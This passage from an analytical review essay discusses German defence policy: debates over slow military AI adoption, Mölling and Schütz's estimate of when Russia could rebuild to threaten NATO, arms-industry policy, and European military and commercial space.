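Other observers also emphasise politics and administration. Chatham House's *Germany rearms* (2026) names the federal system as one cause of delay and describes a fragile governing coalition. Möhring (2026), in *Bundeswehr*, writes that the armed forces need sustained cooperation between ministries as well as money. In Brussels Signal's *From inside the defence industry, an expert asks* (2025), an industry insider complains that procurement protects established companies from newcomers, although the insider may have an interest in changing the rules.

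Structural pacifism is hard to test against these explanations because Verbovszky's concept already includes slow decision-making, so almost any delay can count as evidence for it. A fairer test is whether countries without Germany's history have the same problems.

*The Very Long Game* allows this comparison because its editors asked every contributor to cover the same six topics: how a country thinks about, develops, organises, funds and uses military AI, and how it trains people for it. The results weaken the cultural explanation for Germany's slow adoption. Most of the 25 countries use AI to improve what they already do, and all of them still broadly rely on large amounts of data and human control. The United States struggles to move projects from research into regular procurement. In South Korea and Spain, as in Germany, defence companies are largely cut off from the civilian technology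 industry.

Germany's past may still make these common problems worse. But the book does not show that Germany is slower than comparable countries, because it has no overall measure of progress and its opening chapter calls it misleading to ask which country is ahead.

The group's argument is also open to the democratic objection that elected politicians are entitled to put public consent ahead of military effect, especially for machines that might kill people. Werner (2026), in *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* ("More Ready for War Through AI?"), a study for a Bundeswehr think tank, supports greater use of AI but argues that the public will accept it only if it has a sound ethical basis. The need for consent is a good reason to restrict autonomous weapons, but it does not excuse the unclear project goals and untraceable spending that *Master and Servant* convincingly criticises.

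### German military AI in 2025 and 2026

Germany has far more money for defence than it did when the group conducted its interviews. As of September 2025, it planned to raise annual defence spending to €152.8 billion by 2029, according to Kritik Bakış's *The Strategic Void in Germany’s Defense Debate* (2025), and its planned purchases included armed drones. That total does not show how much will go to AI, so it cannot be used to update the €50 million estimate.

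Policy has changed too. In May 2025 the Bundeswehr activated an armoured brigade for long-term deployment in Lithuania. Chatham House's *Will Germany rearm quickly enough?* (2025) treats this as an early result of a cultural and political transformation. On 22 April 2026 the defence minister presented the Bundeswehr's first official military strategy (Vandakova, *Germany's New Army*, 2026). FPRI's *Reading Germany's Rearmament* (2026) sees the strategy as the latest and largest step in a series of documents going back to 2016, rather than a clean break. Even if structural pacifism was as strong as the Hamburg group believed, it has not prevented these decisions.

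The Bundeswehr has also decided to equip units with loitering munitions, a change from 2023, when the group found few AI projects directly concerned with attacking targets. Werner adds that the Bundeswehr has set up an innovation centre in Erding and a centre for digitalising the army in Munster, and that the navy now tries out new technology during operations. But Werner finds that the Bundeswehr still seems to treat AI as a supplement to traditional weapons and concepts. Borchert and colleagues wrote something similar three years earlier.

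A workshop of 53 German and Estonian specialists in October 2025 reached a harsher verdict. *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for Defence and Resilience"), the resulting paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, lists scattered data, slow decisions and poor detection of small drones (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues, 2026). It describes a "valley of death" of several years between developing a concept and using it, and blames over-cautious leadership, among other things. Because the budget has grown so much, these problems are harder to blame on a lack of money, but they could still result from procurement rules as much as from culture.

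In 2023, Borchert and colleagues expected the Bundeswehr's new AI implementation strategy by the end of that year, but it had still not appeared in January 2024. In March 2026, Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues were still suggesting what a Bundeswehr AI strategy should contain. One of their proposals would let weapons decide and act on their own within a fixed zone, while a human could intervene. Their standard, "human in command", would give machines more freedom than requiring a person to take part in each decision to use force.

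## Rearmament, the arms industry and space

In the DGAP policy brief *Preventing the Next War*, Mölling and Schütz (2023) estimated that Russia could rebuild its forces enough to risk attacking NATO within six to ten years after intensive fighting in Ukraine ends. They wrote it to persuade Germany and its allies to rearm before then. Time is also the main problem in Schütz's later work on the arms industry and space, because Europe wants equipment sooner than its own factories can supply it.

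### Six to ten years

In the German original, *Den nächsten Krieg verhindern* (2023), Mölling and Schütz divide a country's capacity for war into its armed forces, its arms industry and its society's willingness to bear losses. War becomes a danger when a country with that capacity also has an aggressive motive. They regard Russia's motive as well established, pointing to Putin's imperial view of history and the wars in Chechnya, Georgia and Ukraine.

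Most of their evidence is about Russia's military capacity. Its army had suffered badly, but its air force had lost only 10–15% of its equipment, and its missile, cyber and space forces were probably largely intact. Russia could train about 280,000 recruits a year, or nearly 1.7 million in six years and 2.8 million in ten. Its arms industry had raised output in some areas and found ways around sanctions on parts such as microchips and ball bearings.

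This makes a quick recovery plausible, but the figures of six and ten years don't follow from it. A footnote in the German version attributes the estimate to conversations with intelligence services and with planners in the Bundeswehr and NATO, and to public sources such as a report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service. The paper presents no model of how many tanks or officers Russia would need or how fast it could replace them, so readers cannot tell what would shorten six years to four or lengthen ten to fifteen. The recruit totals come from simple multiplication and count everyone who passes through training, whether or not Russia could equip them all.

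NATO's window is a year shorter, at five to nine years, because Russia has to notice NATO's new strength in time to be deterred. If new units appear only shortly before Russia is ready, it may underestimate them and attack anyway. A new production line for tanks or missiles takes at least two years to set up, which leaves about three years of extra output if Russia recovers quickly. The English summary gives NATO six years to prepare, but the paper's reasoning implies a safe deadline of five.

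They describe five paths NATO could take:

| Path | When NATO builds up | Main drawback | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safe than sorry | Heavy investment within two years | High cost in a weak economy | Very low |
| Control is better | In time for a fast Russian recovery | Harder to justify as attention to Ukraine fades | Low |
| Playing with fire | In time for a slow Russian recovery | Little room to react to a miscalculation | Medium to high |
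| Boiling frog | Once Russia's recovery is visible | Russia may attack early | Very high |
| You go to war with the army you have | Once the threat dominates public debate | Too late to deter | Extremely high |

The authors base the risk ratings on their own judgement and rate the earliest possible build-up most favourably. They mention the danger of prompting an early Russian attack only for the two paths on which NATO waits longest. An earlier build-up could also prompt such an attack, though Russia's forces would be weaker then.

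Whichever path it chose, they wanted NATO to gain time by giving Ukraine enough support to have a chance of defeating Russia on Ukrainian territory. They also recommended extending trade restrictions to many more goods, because Russia was relying on large numbers of simple weapons for which older technology was good enough.

### What they ask of Germany

Mölling and Schütz thought the Bundeswehr would be ready too late even if Russia recovered slowly. In 2016 the Bundeswehr had given itself about 15 years to meet its NATO goals, and half of that time had passed without substantial improvement. They predicted that the first of three promised divisions would miss its 2025 deadline. Rühle (2025), who worked at NATO for over 30 years, largely supports this prediction in *German Defense Policy*. He writes that Germany could keep its promise of a complete armoured division by January 2025 only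 by ignoring certain deficiencies.

Mölling and Schütz put quantity before quality in equipment. They wanted Germany to immediately order everything its forces needed, including ammunition and spare parts, and to choose proven weapons that factories could make in large numbers. They expected existing designs to be good enough against Russia. They thought FCAS and the planned MGCS battle tank system would come too late, because production would not start for another 12 to 15 years.

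Their ideas on personnel are weaker. They call recruitment the Bundeswehr's greatest long-term challenge, but mainly suggest giving soldiers a stronger sense of purpose, letting older officers retire early and perhaps shortening reserve training. Kamp, Raik and Vendil Pallin (2025), in *Deterring Russia from Military Aggression Against Europe’s NATO Allies*, put the Bundeswehr at 181,000 troops and Russia's forces at an estimated 1.1 million, and think a return to conscription could help. Rühle doubts it would make much difference in the short term, and notes that the Bundeswehr would at first need only about 30,000 of some 800,000 18-year-olds.

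Mölling and Schütz proposed a compulsory internship in defence-related work, rather than military service, for everyone aged 18 to 65 living in Germany. This would involve tens of millions of people, but Mölling and Schütz do not say how long the internship would last or what it would cost.

The internship is part of their resilience plan, which also includes a national spending target for civil defence. They wanted the federal government, parliament and the states to declare a "Security Decade", a ten-year agreement with extra money and a pause on non-essential regulation. The idea suits a problem that outlasts one parliament, although a later parliament could still cut the money.

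### When could Russia attack?

Within days of the brief's publication, DW's *Russian army threat gives NATO brief window of opportunity* noted that it fitted defence minister Boris Pistorius's new guidelines for the Bundeswehr. Pistorius had presented these earlier that month, so the brief cannot have inspired them. In January 2024 he warned of a possible attack in five to eight years, which is close to the brief's range. Both estimates may simply draw on the same intelligence services, and there is no direct evidence that the brief influenced him.

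One objection is that Russia might be able to attack NATO but not want to. Mölling and Schütz reply that NATO can reliably influence only its own ability to deter. This is a good reason to prepare, but it does not make an attack likely. A war could also start in ways that have little to do with Russia's readiness. Re: Russia's *Waiting for War* (2023), a review of the brief, cites research by the American think tank RAND on how a series of incidents could escalate into a war that neither side had planned.

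The timeline also depends on how the war in Ukraine ends. DW pointed out that the brief assumed a frozen conflict, which few people in Berlin then expected soon. If intensive fighting had stopped on the day of publication, Russia would have been ready between late 2029 and late 2033. Each further year of fighting delays both dates by a year.

Schütz's later work omits this condition. In April 2024 Mölling and Schütz wrote that Germany had to be able to play its part in NATO by 2030 at the latest. In February 2026 Schütz, reporting the warnings of politicians, officers and intelligence officials, wrote that many people thought Russia could be capable of attacking more European countries by the late 2020s. But by the 2023 method, Russia would not have been ready before 2032 even if the fighting had stopped that month.

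Schütz does not explain the difference. Perhaps Russia can rebuild while it fights, whereas the 2023 brief assumed that it would redirect production to rebuilding only after the fighting ended. The later warnings may also concern a smaller attack. Kamp and colleagues expect Moscow to avoid a major war with NATO, especially while it is fighting in Ukraine, but think it may challenge individual members to test the alliance's solidarity. They also think Russia has a reason to act soon, before Europe rearms. A limited test would not require a fully rebuilt army, so it could come in less than six years.

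In February 2025 Rühle found no obvious public alarm in Germany about an imminent attack. Only parts of the defence establishment and some academics argued that Russia might attack the West if it succeeded in Ukraine. Rühle thought a ceasefire could reduce fears further. If Mölling and Schütz are right, a ceasefire would be the worst time to relax, because Russia would then start to recover.

### The 2024 memo on the arms industry

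Mölling and Schütz (2024), in *Eine Industriepolitik für die Rüstung* ("An Industrial Policy for Armaments"), describe an enormous gap between Germany's military goals and what its industry can produce. To close it, they think the government must:

- name its goals for the arms industry and rank them against its other goals;
- coordinate its policies on industry, exports and international cooperation, and direct them centrally;
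- provide enough money.

German rules don't allow companies to stockpile weapons in the hope of selling them later, so they need a contract before they can produce any. In 2024 the defence budget was already overcommitted, which left no room for new contracts. Without new contracts, companies close production lines or use them for other customers, and unused supply chains break down. A shortage of money in one year can therefore reduce what the industry can produce in the next.

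The memo proposes an arms coordinator with authority across ministries, or a single ministry in charge of everything, with parliamentary oversight. It also calls for exemptions from some EU rules on chemicals and sustainability, and for a legal framework for the grey area between peace and war, citing the American Defense Production Act as a model. The memo does not discuss AI, although the Hamburg group had asked the year before for AI to have a place in industrial policy.

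They tell the government to rank its goals but do not say what Germany should give up, which is the politically difficult part. Rühle cites a 2024 poll in which most Germans wanted a bigger defence budget but could not identify anything to cut for it.

Money may also matter less than the memo suggests. Rühle reports that the defence ministry did not spend all of its 2024 budget, partly because of contract problems and late deliveries. Even a fully committed budget can go partly unspent, so coordination may have been as much of a problem as funding. Germany now plans to spend far more, which is likely to make its poor coordination more obvious.

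The paper attributes today's fragile supply chains to earlier efforts to merge and shrink the industry. Kamp and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that Europe operates 12 types of main battle tank while the United States has one. Both can be right, since Europe could build fewer models in more factories.

### Weapons and diplomacy in orbit

India destroyed a satellite with a missile in March 2019, becoming the fourth country to do so after the United States, Russia and China. Four months later, Schütz (2019) warned in *Technology and Strategy* that countries, which had until then used satellites only to support forces on the ground, were close to putting weapons in space.

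Satellites are valuable and hard to protect, so in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first, before it loses its own. The victim of jamming or a cyberattack may not know whom to blame, and may have only minutes to respond. Some satellites detect nuclear launches, and a government that suddenly lost them might assume that a nuclear attack had begun. Schütz recognises that satellites can also calm a crisis, because they let governments see what an opponent is doing and check whether it is keeping to arms control agreements.

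Schütz wanted Germany to try diplomacy but also prepare for it to fail. He suggested that Germany consider joining a treaty proposed by China and Russia to ban weapons in orbit. The draft treaty did not cover cyberattacks or missiles fired from the ground, so it would have allowed tests like India's, which had made the problem urgent. Schütz thought it might still be worthwhile, because weapons in orbit are the most destabilising kind and ground-based missiles can at least deter an attack through the threat of retaliation. He also wanted to bring China and India into two export-control arrangements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, although India had joined both by the end of 2017.

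In case diplomacy failed, the paper supported making space a military domain for NATO, alongside land, sea, air and cyberspace. NATO was already considering this and did so later in 2019. Schütz suggested that jamming or hacking a satellite might trigger Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence, while a physical attack could come under Article 4, which provides only for consultation. This is odd, because destroying a satellite would then bring a weaker response than hacking one. In 2021 NATO said that attacks in space could lead it to invoke Article 5.

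Schütz expected cyberattacks and electronic attacks to be the most likely kind. Soon afterwards, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network cut off Ukrainian authorities and disrupted internet access across Europe, according to Euronews. Juliana Süß writes in SWP's *European Autonomy in Space* (2026) that in September 2025 Germany reported a Russian satellite apparently shadowing one that the Bundeswehr uses for communications. Her *Resilience as a response to Russian threats in space* (2026) leaves open whether to answer such threats with weapons in orbit.

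### From American to European commercial space

In *Revolutionary by Design*, Schütz (2020) gives the state much of the credit for the success of America's private space industry. NASA provided companies with a market, investment, technical challenges and its own know-how until they were confident enough to start commercial ventures. It increasingly bought services, such as cargo delivery to the International Space Station, instead of owning and operating every spacecraft itself. Schütz attributes this policy to geopolitical rivalry, a security establishment used to developing technology, and an American dislike of big government.

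In *Buying Time, Building Sovereignty*, published on 9 February 2026, Schütz asks how Europe could do something similar. The hope is that government orders make technology cheaper, which makes new businesses possible, and that these businesses attract private money to pay for further improvements. Schütz sees three tensions that make this difficult.

European forces need satellites soon, and foreign suppliers may deliver them faster, but buying abroad does little to build up European industry. In Germany, spending about €5 billion a year would require the industry to at least double its capacity, which Schütz considers unrealistic. SWP reports that Germany intends to spend even more, €35 billion on military space over five years (an average of €7 billion a year), while the whole European space industry has sales of around €8.5 billion.

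**Private initiative and regulation.** The European Space Agency (ESA) has chosen five start-ups to develop rockets and expects them to reach orbit by 2027. The EU is debating a Space Act with new rules on debris, cybersecurity and safety, which could be expensive for small companies. Schütz bases much of this criticism on statements from the German aerospace industry association and the US government, which both have an interest in lighter rules.

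European companies specialised in large, complex satellites for high orbits, but demand has moved to large groups of small satellites in low orbits. Commercial customers accounted for about half of the industry's sales in the early 2010s but only about a quarter in 2024. Governments therefore have to decide how much support to give established companies and how much to give newcomers.

Schütz recommends buying from European and foreign suppliers in parallel, using the foreign ones for urgent needs. ESA normally gives each member country's companies a share of the work, and Schütz would balance these shares across all of ESA's projects instead of within each one. He also wants governments to set technical challenges for companies in areas besides rockets, buy European where feasible, and create a public investment fund. He would model the fund on In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investor that spends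 only around €100–150 million a year.

The recommendation to keep at least two suppliers in critical areas is harder to reconcile with the rest. Schütz also expects some companies to merge or close, and acknowledges doubts that even the United States has enough demand for more than one heavy-rocket provider. SWP puts European demand at about 1% of the world launch market. A second European heavy rocket would probably need subsidies for a long time. That may be justified for security, but it would not make the industry more commercial.

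SWP instead starts by asking which American services Europe would suffer most from losing. In March 2025 the United States stopped sending satellite data to Ukraine, including images from the commercial company Maxar. SWP gives priority to military reconnaissance, missile early warning, reliable navigation and the tracking of objects in space. It is less worried about rockets, because American companies want European customers, though it still warns against complete dependence on SpaceX. Schütz gives rockets a great deal of attention and lists the military services Europe needs without ranking them. In 2024 Mölling and Schütz had advised the German government to rank its goals, and SWP comes closer than Schütz to doing this for space.

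The ranking also shows where Europe could act quickly. SWP thinks that commercial suppliers such as the Finnish company ICEYE could soon fill gaps in reconnaissance, while European early-warning satellites will at first only supplement American ones. For navigation, it recommends a backup system of ground-based transmitters, which would need no new satellites or rockets. Britain plans to have such a system by 2028.
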